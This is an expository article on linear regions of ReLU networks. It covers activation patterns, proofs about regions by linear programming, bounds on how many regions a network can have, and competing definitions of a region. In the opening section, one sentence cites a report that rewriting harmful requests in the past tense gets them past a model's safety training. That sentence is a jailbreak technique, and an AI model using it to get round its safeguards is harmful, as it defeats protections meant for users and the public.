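# Linear regions of ReLU networks as an exact test of whether two inputs are computed the same way

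## What a linear region is and what the inputs in it share

A linear region of a neural network is a part of its input space on which the network acts as one affine map, multiplying the input by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. Networks whose only nonlinear component is the rectified linear unit (ReLU) divide their input space into finitely many such regions, each with flat sides. Two inputs in the same region go through the same arithmetic, so anything proved about the region's matrix and vector holds for every input there, including untested ones.

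Developers test a network on a finite list of inputs and then release it to people who will supply other inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of testing as the default way to assess deep learning systems. It adds that whether good results carry over depends on the mechanism inside the network, which test scores cannot identify. Two networks can have identical outputs even though one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. Small changes to an input can matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of harmful requests that get past a model's safety training when rewritten in the past tense.

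Sifakis (2026) explains in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a test can refute a property by finding a counterexample, but no finite set of passed tests proves the property for all inputs. This point is older than neural networks and applies to ordinary programs too. For those programs, engineers at least have coverage criteria, such as the share of statements or branches that the tests have run. Sifakis finds no meaningful equivalent for AI systems.

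A ReLU network has something like branches, because each unit either passes a number on or replaces it with zero. The full list of which units do which determines the rest of the computation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a looser check for AI systems in general, which is to find the reason some regularity holds on the training data and then test whether that reason still applies to each new input. In a ReLU network, requiring two inputs to give the same list is an exact and very strict version of requiring the same reason to apply to both.

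### Neurons, layers and ReLUs

A neuron, or unit, is a function that takes a list of numbers $h$, multiplies each by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant $b$ (the bias), and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to the total. Its output is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The total before the activation function is the neuron's preactivation. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same list as input, and the outputs of one layer form the input of the next. Every layer before the final one is a hidden layer. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of handwritten digits, in which the network takes an image as a list of pixel values and outputs a score for each of the ten digits.

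If one stacks the weights of a layer as the rows of a matrix $W$, all its preactivations together are $Wh + b$. A function of this form is an affine map. Two affine maps in a row make another affine map, since

$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2).$$

So a network without activation functions, however deep, could do no more than one matrix and one vector can. Activation functions remove this limit. Older networks mostly used smooth S-shaped curves. The ReLU, which Nair and Hinton first applied to neural networks in 2010, is simpler. It computes $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive preactivation unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron is "on" when its preactivation is positive and "off" when it is negative or zero.

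In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron's preactivation is zero along a straight line in the plane. The neuron is on to one side of the line and off on the other. The trading firm Jane Street has published pictures of this. Eight first-layer neurons give eight lines, which cut the plane into 37 pieces, far fewer than the $2^8 = 256$ combinations of eight on-off states. The second layer adds more lines. They are straight within each piece, because the second layer's input is an affine function of the original input there, and they bend where they cross a first-layer line.

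With more than two input dimensions, the lines become hyperplanes, and each neuron's "on" side is a half-space, the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality. An intersection of finitely many half-spaces is a polyhedron. A bounded polyhedron is a polytope, though many authors use "polytope" for both.

### From an activation pattern to an affine map

The activation pattern of an input is the list that records, for every ReLU neuron in the network, whether it is on or off. An activation region is the set of all inputs with one given pattern. (The literature has several competing definitions of "linear region"; this is the one that follows most directly from the network's wiring.)

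To find the affine map of a region, take any input in it, run the network, and write down the pattern. For each hidden layer $\ell$, form a diagonal matrix $D_\ell$ with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For any input with this pattern, applying the ReLUs of layer $\ell$ gives the same result as multiplying by $D_\ell$: a 1 keeps the preactivation, a 0 deletes it. Every ReLU then disappears from the formula. With two hidden layers and an output layer without ReLUs, the network becomes

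$$f(x) = W_3D_2\big(W_2D_1(W_1x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3 = Tx + t,$$

where

$$T = W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1, \qquad t = W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + W_3D_2b_2 + b_3.$$

A deeper network has more factors of the same kind. The weights and biases are the same for all inputs, so $T$ and $t$ depend on the input only through the zeros and ones in the $D$ matrices. Two inputs with the same pattern of zeros and ones therefore have the same $T$ and $t$, which is what it means here for the network to compute them the same way.

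The same substitution gives the region's borders. The first layer's preactivations are $W_1x + b_1$ and the second layer's are $W_2D_1(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, both affine in $x$. An input lies in the region if the preactivation is greater than 0 for every neuron the pattern lists as on and at most 0 for every neuron it lists as off. This gives one linear inequality per hidden neuron, the same count as in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019).

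The formulas that determine where a pattern occurs can use the pattern itself without being circular, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show layer by layer in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The formula for the first layer doesn't involve the pattern, so its inequalities hold exactly when the first-layer neurons are in the listed states. When they are, the formula for the second layer is correct, and its inequalities hold exactly when the second-layer neurons are in their listed states. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the last hidden layer.

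An intersection of half-spaces is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that activation regions are convex for every piecewise linear activation function. Neighbouring regions usually have different maps, but a ReLU network is continuous, so the two maps agree on the border the regions share. A proof about one region can therefore include its border by using non-strict inequalities in place of strict ones.

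*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the construction beyond plain layered networks, to convolutional layers (common in image recognition), pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation, a rescaling step that becomes an affine map after training. Today's language models are transformers, which are not networks of this kind.

### A worked network

Stargalla and colleagues use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output and no biases. The first-layer neurons have the preactivations $x$, $y$ and $-y$, and their outputs after the ReLU are $a$, $b$ and $c$. The second-layer neurons have the preactivations $-a + b - c$, $b$ and $c$. The output neuron takes the second layer's first output, subtracts the second and adds the third, so the network computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$.

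For the input $(1, 3)$, the first-layer preactivations $x$, $y$ and $-y$ are 1, 3 and −3, so the first two neurons are on and the third is off. The layer outputs $(1, 3, 0)$. The second-layer preactivations are $-1 + 3 - 0 = 2$, 3 and 0, so again the first two neurons are on and the third is off. The network's output is $2 - 3 + 0 = -1$. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the activation pattern is 110110.

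The region contains every input with this same activation pattern. In the first layer, the pattern requires $x > 0$, $y > 0$ and $-y \le 0$. The second-layer preactivations are then $-x + y$, $y$ and $0$, so the pattern also requires $-x + y > 0$, $y > 0$ again, and $0 \le 0$, which always holds. The inequalities $x > 0$ and $y > x$ imply the other four, so the region is the set of points that satisfy these two, a wedge above the diagonal. The output there is $(-x + y) - y = -x$.

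The same procedure gives the rest of the plane:

| Where the input lies | Activation pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x > 0$, $y > x$ | 110110 | $-x$ |
| $x > 0$, $0 < y \le x$ | 110010 | $-y$ |
| $x > 0$, $y < 0$ | 101001 | $-y$ |
| $x \le 0$, $y < 0$ | 001001 | $-y$ |
| $x \le 0$, $y > 0$ | 010110 | 0 |

The horizontal axis, where $y = 0$, splits into two half-lines with patterns of their own, and the output on both is 0.

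Three of the rows have different activation patterns but the same output formula. Two inputs have sameness of route if their activation patterns are identical, and sameness of function if the same affine map applies to both. The points $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ have sameness of function but not sameness of route. Sameness of route implies sameness of function, because the pattern determines $T$ and $t$. Sameness of route is also easy to check, by running the network on both inputs and comparing their activation patterns, which are lists of zeros and ones.

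### Testing a point and proving a property

Suppose someone wants this network's output to be at most 0 and at least −2, and tests it at $(1, 3)$. The output is −1, which meets both requirements. In the rest of the wedge, the results for the two requirements are very different.

The output is at most 0 throughout the wedge, since it equals $-x$ and every $x$ there is positive. In a larger network nobody can see this at a glance, but a linear program can establish it. A linear program maximises or minimises an affine function subject to a finite list of linear inequalities, and standard software routinely solves large ones. Here the program is to maximise $-x$ subject to $x \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$. The maximum is 0, reached on the border, so the output is at most 0 for every input in the region. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) observes that minimising the output of a ReLU network on a single region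 is a linear programming problem. The objective comes from $T$ and $t$, and the constraints are the region's inequalities.

The requirement that the output be at least −2 fails at $(5, 6)$, where the output is −5. That input has the same pattern as $(1, 3)$, 110110, so the network applies exactly the same map to both. Passing the test at $(1, 3)$ was still no evidence that the requirement holds in the rest of the region. Within the wedge, it holds only where $x \le 2$. Guaranteeing the requirement throughout a region takes a proof about the map, and that proof can fail even when every test so far has passed.

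If the region is a polytope, we can also do the check by evaluating the network at the region's corners, because an affine function on a polytope takes its largest and smallest values there. For example, if we only consider inputs with $y \le 10$, the wedge becomes a triangle with corners $(0, 0)$, $(0, 10)$ and $(10, 10)$, where the outputs are 0, 0 and −10. These three values prove that the output is at most 0 throughout the triangle, and the third corner is a counterexample to "at least −2". Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use the same property of corners to prove that a network's output is positive across a region, after noting that success at sampled points does not guarantee success everywhere in between. But a region can have too many corners to check. A box in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small digit image, has $2^{784}$ corners, whereas a linear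 program does not need to list them.

One does not have to trust the software that solves the program either. In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) represents the proof as a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality of the region, that combine those inequalities into the desired property. In the triangle, for example, the output is at least −10. Adding the inequalities $x - y \le 0$ and $y \le 10$, each with multiplier 1, proves this by giving $x \le 10$, which is the same as $-x \ge -10$. Finding the multipliers may take a solver, but anyone can check them using only exact arithmetic.

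What can one conclude from tests alone, with no linear program? Something, if several tested points lie in one region and the property is convex, meaning that whenever two outputs satisfy it, every output on the segment between them does too. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them all; for three points in the plane it is the triangle they span. The rule is that if tested points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ share a region and all their outputs satisfy a convex property, then so does the output of every point in their convex hull. Every such point is a weighted average $\lambda_1x_1 + \dots + \lambda_kx_k$, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. It lies in the region because the region is convex, and an affine map sends an average to the same average of the outputs:

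$$f(\lambda_1x_1 + \dots + \lambda_kx_k) = \lambda_1f(x_1) + \dots + \lambda_kf(x_k).$$

In the wedge, the points $(1, 3)$, $(2, 9)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ have outputs −1, −2 and −0.5. All three outputs are at least −2, so every point in the triangle with these corners also passes. The failing point $(5, 6)$ lies outside that triangle.

This works only if the property is convex. The requirement "at most −4 or at least −2" is not convex. The outputs at $(1, 3)$ and $(5, 6)$ meet it, but the output halfway between them, at $(3, 4.5)$, is −3, which does not. Many properties of practical interest are convex. For example, "the score for seven is higher than every other score" is a list of linear inequalities on the outputs, so if the network classifies a hundred images in one region as sevens, it also classifies every blend of them as a seven.

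However, the rule covers only the hull of the tested points, and the hull of $k$ points has no volume in a space of $k$ or more dimensions, just as two points in the plane span only a segment. For the digit images, the hull would need at least 785 tested points in a single region to have any volume. A linear program covers the whole region from a single point, since one run of the network gives the pattern, the map and all the inequalities.

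### The same map can give different answers

If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are in the same region, adding the same vector to both changes their outputs by the same amount, as long as neither input leaves the region. The outputs themselves differ by $T(x - x')$, which is zero only in special cases.

Two inputs in the same linear region can also be assigned different classes. A classifier assigns the class with the highest score, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. Within a region, the difference between two scores is an affine function, as *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so the boundary there is a piece of a hyperplane and can pass through the middle of the region.

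The exclusive-or problem gives a compact example. The output should be positive when two inputs of size 1 have opposite signs and negative when their signs agree. The network

$$f(x, y) = 2\max(0, x + y + 1) - 3\max(0, x + y) - 1$$

gets all four cases right. Where $x + y$ is positive, both ReLUs are on and the network is the single map $-x - y + 1$, the same map that Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, give for this region of their exclusive-or network. It changes sign along the line $x + y = 1$. At $(0.2, 0.2)$ the output is 0.6, and at $(1, 1)$ it is −1: one route, one map, two classes. To show that a whole region belongs to one class, one has to prove that the boundary does not cross it, which is again a linear program.

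All of this requires a property that can be written as a condition on numbers. Sifakis distinguishes systems that meet this requirement, such as a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed command, from systems whose outputs a person has to interpret, such as a chatbot answering a question about a capital city. A linear program can include the constraint "speed at most 30" but not "an appropriate reply". Sifakis also objects to using activation patterns to measure test coverage, because exercising a network's internal patterns is not the same as covering the situations that matter for safety. This criticism of coverage scores seems right, since a count of visited regions doesn't show which of them contain a pedestrian at dusk. The argument from regions doesn't depend on such a count, because it concerns one property and one region at a time, and within that region it holds equally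 for tested and untested inputs.

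## 1975 to 2018: the largest number of regions a network can have

Extending a proof about one region to the whole input space means repeating it for every other region, so the number of regions matters. The first researchers to count regions instead wanted to know how complicated a function a network of a given shape can compute, and they used the largest possible number of regions as the measure. They relied on a theorem about cutting space with hyperplanes that Zaslavsky published in 1975.

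### Cutting space with one layer

With one hidden layer, the activation regions are the pieces into which the neurons' hyperplanes cut the input space. By Zaslavsky's theorem, $m$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions make at most

$$R(m, d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i}$$

pieces, where $\binom{m}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ things out of $m$. They make exactly this many when they are in general position. In the plane, that means no two lines are parallel and no three pass through the same point.

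Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, sketch a proof for the plane by adding the lines one at a time. The empty plane is one region. A new line crosses each of the $m$ existing lines at a different point. These points divide the new line into $m + 1$ segments, and each segment cuts one old region in two. The count therefore runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

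Three lines give $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$ regions, one fewer than the eight combinations of on and off. The lines enclose a triangle, and in the missing combination each neuron has the opposite of its state inside the triangle. Eight lines give $1 + 8 + 28 = 37$, the number in Jane Street's picture.

If $m$ is at most $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^m$, so every combination of on and off neurons occurs somewhere. For example, three planes that meet like two walls and a floor cut space into eight pieces. A layer of 22 neurons that takes a 784-pixel digit image can have $2^{22} = 4{,}194{,}304$ regions. The number of regions grows much more slowly once the neurons far outnumber the inputs. With two inputs, doubling the neurons then only about quadruples the regions.

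### Folding

A second layer can do more than add its own cuts to those of the first, because the first layer can send different parts of the input space to the same place. The simplest example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval $[0, 1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second half. Within the interval, two ReLUs compute it, in the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives:

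$$m(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Up to $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, only the first neuron is on and the slope is 2. Above $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the second neuron is on as well, and the slope is $2 - 4 = -2$.

The tent map folds the interval $[0, 1]$ at its midpoint and stretches each half over the whole interval, so 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. A second tent map bends where its input is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The first map sends both $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and $\tfrac{3}{4}$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so this one bend adds two bends to the overall function, which now has four pieces. Each further tent map doubles the number of pieces.

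Ten tent maps applied in a row have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ pieces, each $1/1024$ wide and with slope 1,024 or −1,024. They need only 20 neurons, in ten layers of two, because the next layer's weights can include the factors 2 and −4. A single layer with 20 neurons makes at most 21 pieces on a line, and a single layer would need 1,023 neurons to make 1,024 pieces.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect in higher dimensions as folding space. A layer that computes $|x|$ and $|y|$ folds the plane along both axes and lays the four quadrants on top of one another, so whatever the later layers do to that one quadrant appears in all four. *A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks* (2019) states the general rule in terms of adding and composing functions, with a wider layer adding pieces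 and a further layer multiplying them.

Folding also shows how strict the same-region test is. The first tent map sends 0.3 and 0.7 to the same number, so the 18 neurons in the other nine layers are in the same state for both inputs. The two activation patterns differ in only one of 20 entries, but the inputs still lie in different regions, and their affine maps have slopes of opposite sign.

### Lower bounds: what depth makes possible

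To show that a network shape allows many regions, one set of weights that produces them is enough. Pascanu and colleagues constructed such weights for networks with $n_0$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$. They count as one region any maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is affine, and prove that the largest possible number is at least

$$R(n_L, n_0) \cdot \lfloor n_1/n_0 \rfloor \cdot \lfloor n_2/n_0 \rfloor \cdots \lfloor n_{L-1}/n_0 \rfloor,$$

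where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. The first factor, $R(n_L, n_0)$, is Zaslavsky's count for the last layer, and the remaining factors multiply to the number of copies that the earlier layers make of it. A year later Montúfar and colleagues, with the same definition of a region, raised each of the remaining factors to the power $n_0$:

$$R(n_L, n_0) \cdot \lfloor n_1/n_0 \rfloor^{n_0} \cdot \lfloor n_2/n_0 \rfloor^{n_0} \cdots \lfloor n_{L-1}/n_0 \rfloor^{n_0}.$$

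Their construction divides each layer's neurons into $n_0$ groups, one per input dimension. Each group of $p$ neurons computes a zigzag function with $p$ linear pieces, which folds its input into $p$ overlapping segments. Together the groups cut part of the input space into a grid of $p^{n_0}$ cells and map every cell onto the same unit cube. The next layer repeats the process on that cube.

A ReLU network with two inputs and three layers of four neurons can have 176 linear regions. The first layer uses two neurons per input to fold each input once, which makes a grid of four cells. The second layer folds again and makes 16. The third layer does not fold. Its four neurons correspond to four lines in general position across the unit square, which cut it into $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$ pieces. The folds copy these pieces into all 16 cells, which gives $16 \times 11 = 176$ regions. A single layer of 12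 neurons on the same two inputs has at most $1 + 12 + 66 = 79$.

The first of the two formulas gives $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 11 = 44$ for this network, too few to settle the comparison. Pascanu and colleagues obtained 176, but through a separate construction for layers exactly twice as wide as the input. The table continues the comparison for two inputs.

| Hidden neurons | One layer: at most | Layers of four: the maximum is at least |
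|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 37 | 44 |
| 12 | 79 | 176 |
| 16 | 137 | 704 |
| 20 | 211 | 2,816 |

Deep networks have more weights per neuron, but the deep network here can have more regions even when the number of weights and biases is equal. With one output, the three layers of four have 57 weights and biases, and the single layer of 12 has 49. A single layer of 14 neurons also has 57, but it allows at most 106 regions, fewer than the deep network can have.

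The constructions also don't need finely tuned weights. In *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima (2025) write out the weights of Montúfar's network, which are those of the tent map when there are two neurons per input. They then prove that the largest number of regions still grows exponentially with depth when every weight and bias must be −1, 0 or 1.

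### Upper bounds and bottlenecks

Other weights might give more regions than these constructions, but a network with $N$ hidden neurons has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, which is 4,096 for three layers of four neurons. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) proved that a network with $m$ inputs and $n$ layers of width $k$ has at most on the order of $k^{mn}$ activation patterns, whatever its weights. This bound is much lower than $2^N$ when the network has few inputs.

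The proof goes layer by layer. Inside a region made by the earlier layers, each new neuron switches at a single hyperplane, so Zaslavsky's formula limits how many pieces the new layer can cut that region into. Multiplying these limits over the layers gives the bound. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the bound grows at the same rate as the number of regions in Montúfar's construction, so the construction is close to the best possible in this sense.

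Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, sharpened the bound by keeping track of dimension. If only $j$ neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output there has at most $j$ dimensions. Later layers then cut a space of at most $j$ dimensions, and no later layer can restore the ones that are gone. Their ceiling is a sum of products of the form

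$$\binom{n_1}{k_1}\binom{n_2}{k_2}\cdots\binom{n_L}{k_L},$$

with one product for each list of whole numbers $k_1, \dots, k_L$, from 0 upwards, in which no $k_l$ exceeds $n_0$, $n_l$ or the difference $n_i - k_i$ of any earlier layer $i$. One can read $k_l$ as a number of neurons that are off in layer $l$, which leaves $n_l - k_l$ on and caps the dimension for everything after it.

For two inputs and three layers of four neurons, the upper bound is $11^3 = 1{,}331$, so the maximum lies between 176 and 1,331. For a single input and at least three neurons in every layer, Serra and colleagues show that the maximum is exactly $(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1) \cdots (n_L + 1)$. They reach it by reversing one neuron in Montúfar's zigzag. In the original zigzag, all the neurons are off at one end of the line, so the output there is constant and later layers cannot divide it. Reversing one neuron removes this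 constant stretch. Twenty neurons, arranged in four layers of three and two layers of four, can then make $4^4 \cdot 5^2 = 6{,}400$ pieces, over six times as many as the ten tent maps.

The dimension argument matters most when there are many inputs. For a network with 784-pixel images as input and 22 neurons in two layers, Serra's ceiling is only 23 regions if the first layer has one neuron and the second has 21. When the first neuron is on, it passes on a single number, and 21 neurons can cut a line into at most 22 pieces. When it is off, the second layer receives a constant, which adds one more region. The ceiling is 2,449,868 with 11 neurons in each layer and 4,194,303 with 21 followed by one. A narrow layer near the input limits everything after it, which Serra and colleagues call the bottleneck effect.

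All three figures are below the 4,194,304 regions that a single layer of 22 neurons can reach. Serra and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, one layer allows more regions than several layers of equal width with the same total number of neurons.

They were also the first to count the regions of trained networks exactly. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits for each of the 21 ways to split 22 neurons between two hidden layers, and counted every region within the permitted range of pixel values. The method gives each neuron a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses an optimisation program to list the combinations that some input can produce. This is slow even for 22 neurons. As with the upper bound, moving neurons from the first layer to the second affected the counts differently from moving them the other way.

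Among networks with at least four neurons in every layer, the number of regions was related to accuracy on both the training and the test images. This is weak evidence that the regions themselves matter, because the layer widths varied along with the number of regions.

### Expressive power and the case for depth

A network's expressive power is the range of functions it can compute with some choice of weights. Pascanu and colleagues wanted to explain why deep networks did better in practice than shallow ones. They reasoned that a ReLU classifier can approximate a curved boundary between two classes only with flat pieces, so a network that can use more pieces can follow the curve more closely. Montúfar and colleagues illustrate this with two trained classifiers of 20 hidden neurons each. The one with two layers of ten matched the desired boundary more accurately than the one with a single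 layer.

A function with too few pieces cannot approximate one that oscillates often. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) makes this rigorous with repeated tent maps. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that small deep networks compute functions that a shallow network cannot approximate without exponentially many neurons. For example, the graph of the ten repeated tent maps crosses the line $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$ at 1,024 points. A function with 21 pieces crosses it at most 21 times, so it stays on one side for most of the interval and misses nearly every triangle on the other side.

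A network can have a great many pieces and still fit a given function badly. Pascanu and colleagues call the number of regions an upper bound on flexibility, because the pieces are not independent. A few dozen weights determine all 1,024 pieces of the repeated tent map, so adjusting one piece moves others. Pascanu and colleagues regard this dependence as an advantage, because a deep network that could set every piece separately would overfit badly, whereas linked pieces suit functions that look complicated but have a repeating structure.

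Serra's result for many inputs is a more serious problem for the case for depth, since images have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Pascanu and colleagues had already argued in 2013 that real data probably lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that only the regions along that surface matter. If so, the effective number of inputs is small and depth regains its advantage. This seems plausible for images, but it means one should count the regions near the data rather than all the regions in the input space.

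*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) still presents Montúfar's bound on the maximum number of regions as the mathematical reason for preferring depth to width. Berzal also warns that approximation theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right weights or that the trained network will generalise.

### One network and the maximum over all of them

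A particular network can have far fewer regions than the largest possible number. Ten layers of two neurons can compute a function with 1,024 linear pieces on $[0, 1]$. The same ten layers can compute $f(x) = x$ there, which has one piece, if the first neuron in each layer passes its input on unchanged and the second always outputs zero. A bound that depends only on the layer widths is the same for both networks.

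Raghu and colleagues objected that the early lower bounds relied on extreme weights chosen by hand, with no evidence that a network trained on data ever resembles the result. Montúfar and colleagues partly replied that their networks are not isolated cases. Every region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights destroys none of them, and random weights have a non-zero chance of producing at least as many regions. They concede that this chance may be very small. The objection still stands, and it led others to study average counts instead.

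An estimate that uses the trained weights can also be poor. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018), Serra and Ramalingam lowered the upper bound for the digit networks by accounting for neurons that cannot switch, either anywhere in the pixel range or within a given region. This closed 98.3% of the gap between the old bound and the exact count for networks with a layer of 21 neurons followed by a layer of one, but less than 4% for networks with at least four neurons in each layer.

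An upper bound holds for every network of a given shape, trained or not, so it limits the work of a complete proof. If proving a property takes one linear program per region, 1,331 programs are always enough for the network with two inputs and three layers of four neurons. For the digit networks, which have only 22 hidden neurons, 11 in each layer, the bound is 2,449,868 programs.

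## 2014 to 2026: six definitions of a region and the cost of counting

These bounds apply to different quantities. Pascanu and Montúfar counted connected sets of inputs on which the network is affine, while Raghu's bound is on activation patterns. Stargalla and colleagues compared 22 papers from 2014 to 2026 and found six definitions of a linear region, which can give different counts for the same network. The definition also determines which inputs are in the same region, so it matters when extending a result from one input to others.

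### The six definitions

An open set contains none of its border points and a closed set contains all of them. A set is full-dimensional if it has volume, or area in a plane. The right-hand column gives the counts for the network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$.

| Name | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern | 7 |
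| Proper activation region | A full-dimensional activation region | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of a partition into as few convex pieces as possible, which meet face to face and have one affine map each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the network is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which the network is affine | 3 |
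| Affine region | A largest possible full-dimensional set on which the network is affine, connected or not | 3 |

Two of the seven activation patterns occur only on the halves of the horizontal axis. A half-line has no area, so there are five proper activation regions.

The output is $-y$ in three of the five areas, which together form a wedge with an angle of 225° at the origin. A convex wedge has an angle of at most 180°, so this one must be split in two to get convex regions, for example along the lower half of the vertical axis. With the area where the output is $-x$ and the area where it is 0, the two parts make four regions. The remaining definitions don't require convexity, so they give three regions.

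Other functions separate these last definitions too. Stargalla and colleagues mention

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -y) - \max(0, x - y),$$

which is 0 in the upper left and lower right quadrants of the plane. The other two quadrants each split into two pieces with maps of their own. The two zero quadrants touch only at the origin. As open sets they are separate, which makes six open connected regions. As closed sets they share the origin and count as one, which makes five.

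For closed connected and affine regions to differ, the same map has to apply in two places that do not touch. The function

$$b(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1) + \max(0, x - 2)$$

is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$, falls back to 0 at $x = 2$ and stays there. It has four closed connected regions but only three affine regions, because both flat ends belong to the zero map.

Experts mix these definitions up. Hanin and Rolnick use "activation region" only for full-dimensional regions. Stargalla and colleagues classify Pascanu's regions as open connected and Montúfar's as closed connected, although both are largest connected sets on which the network is affine. They also found that Wang's 2022 algorithm for counting closed connected regions does not count them correctly, but does count open connected regions after a small correction. Their own conference paper had a mistake about open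 connected regions, which ChatGPT 5.6 pointed out when they used it to proofread the extended version.

For every ReLU network, the counts in the table never increase from one row to the next. Proper activation regions are a subset of the activation regions. With their borders added, they form a partition into convex pieces with one affine map each. The number of convex regions is the smallest number of pieces in any such partition, so it cannot exceed the number of proper activation regions. The interior of each convex piece is open and connected, so it lies inside a single open connected region. Every open connected region contains at least one of these interiors, so there are at least as many convex pieces as open connected regions. Adding borders can then merge touching regions that have the same map, and dropping connectedness can merge separate regions that have the same map, but neither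 change splits a region.

### Sameness of route and sameness of function

A ReLU network can compute the identity function $f(x) = x$ as $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$. This network has three activation patterns, one each for positive inputs, negative inputs and zero, so it has three activation regions and two proper activation regions. Under the other four definitions it has one region, as does any other network that computes the identity.

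Two inputs in the same activation region or proper activation region therefore take the same route through the network, and these regions depend on how the network is written. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero splits some of these regions in two without changing any output. Convex, open connected, closed connected and affine regions depend only on the function the network computes. Two inputs in the same region of these kinds are mapped by the same affine function, and most of the definitions add a condition about shape or connectedness. Neurons with zero outgoing weights can be added without limit, so the number of activation regions can exceed the number of affine regions by any amount.

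To extend a test result from one input to another, it seems better to rely on the two inputs having the same function than on their having the same active neurons. If the same map applies to both, as $-y$ does to $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ in the small network, it should not matter which neurons produced it.

However, a property proved on a larger region must hold at more points. Suppose the output must be positive. The map $-y$ is positive throughout the activation region of $(1, -1)$, where $x > 0$ and $y < 0$. But the affine region also contains $(3, 2)$, where the same map gives −2.

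The rule that extends a convex property from tested points to their convex hull also fails. The function $b$ outputs 0 at both −1 and 3, and the zero map applies at both, but $b$ outputs 1 at their midpoint, 1. A tester who required an output of at most 0.5 would have passed both endpoints and missed the failure between them. Requiring the region to be connected doesn't fix this. The function $\max(0, \min(x, y))$ is 0 on a connected, L-shaped region that contains $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, but 0.5 at their midpoint.

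Convex regions restore the rule, but the smallest partition into convex regions need not be unique. A cut along the lower half of the vertical axis gives four convex regions and separates $(1, -1)$ from $(-1, -1)$. A cut from the origin through $(3, -1)$ also gives four, but leaves the two points together. Whether they share a convex region therefore depends on the choice of partition.

Checking whether a network applies the same function to two given inputs also takes little compute, since it only requires multiplying out the matrices for each input and comparing the resulting maps. The comparison is meaningful only for inputs in full-dimensional activation regions, so inputs on a border need care. For example, at the border point $(3, 0)$ the small network has the pattern 100000, whose map is zero, although the map is $-y$ immediately above and below.

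An activation region is a single convex set, and one run of the network yields all its inequalities. Describing every input that shares a tested input's affine map is much harder, because an affine region can consist of many polytopes scattered across the space. Activation regions are therefore the practical unit for proofs, even though sharing one is a stricter condition than the argument requires. As a compromise, some researchers have tried merging regions whose maps are nearly equal.

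### Counting with one hidden layer

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. The certificate is such an assignment, which is quick to check even though finding one may take very long.

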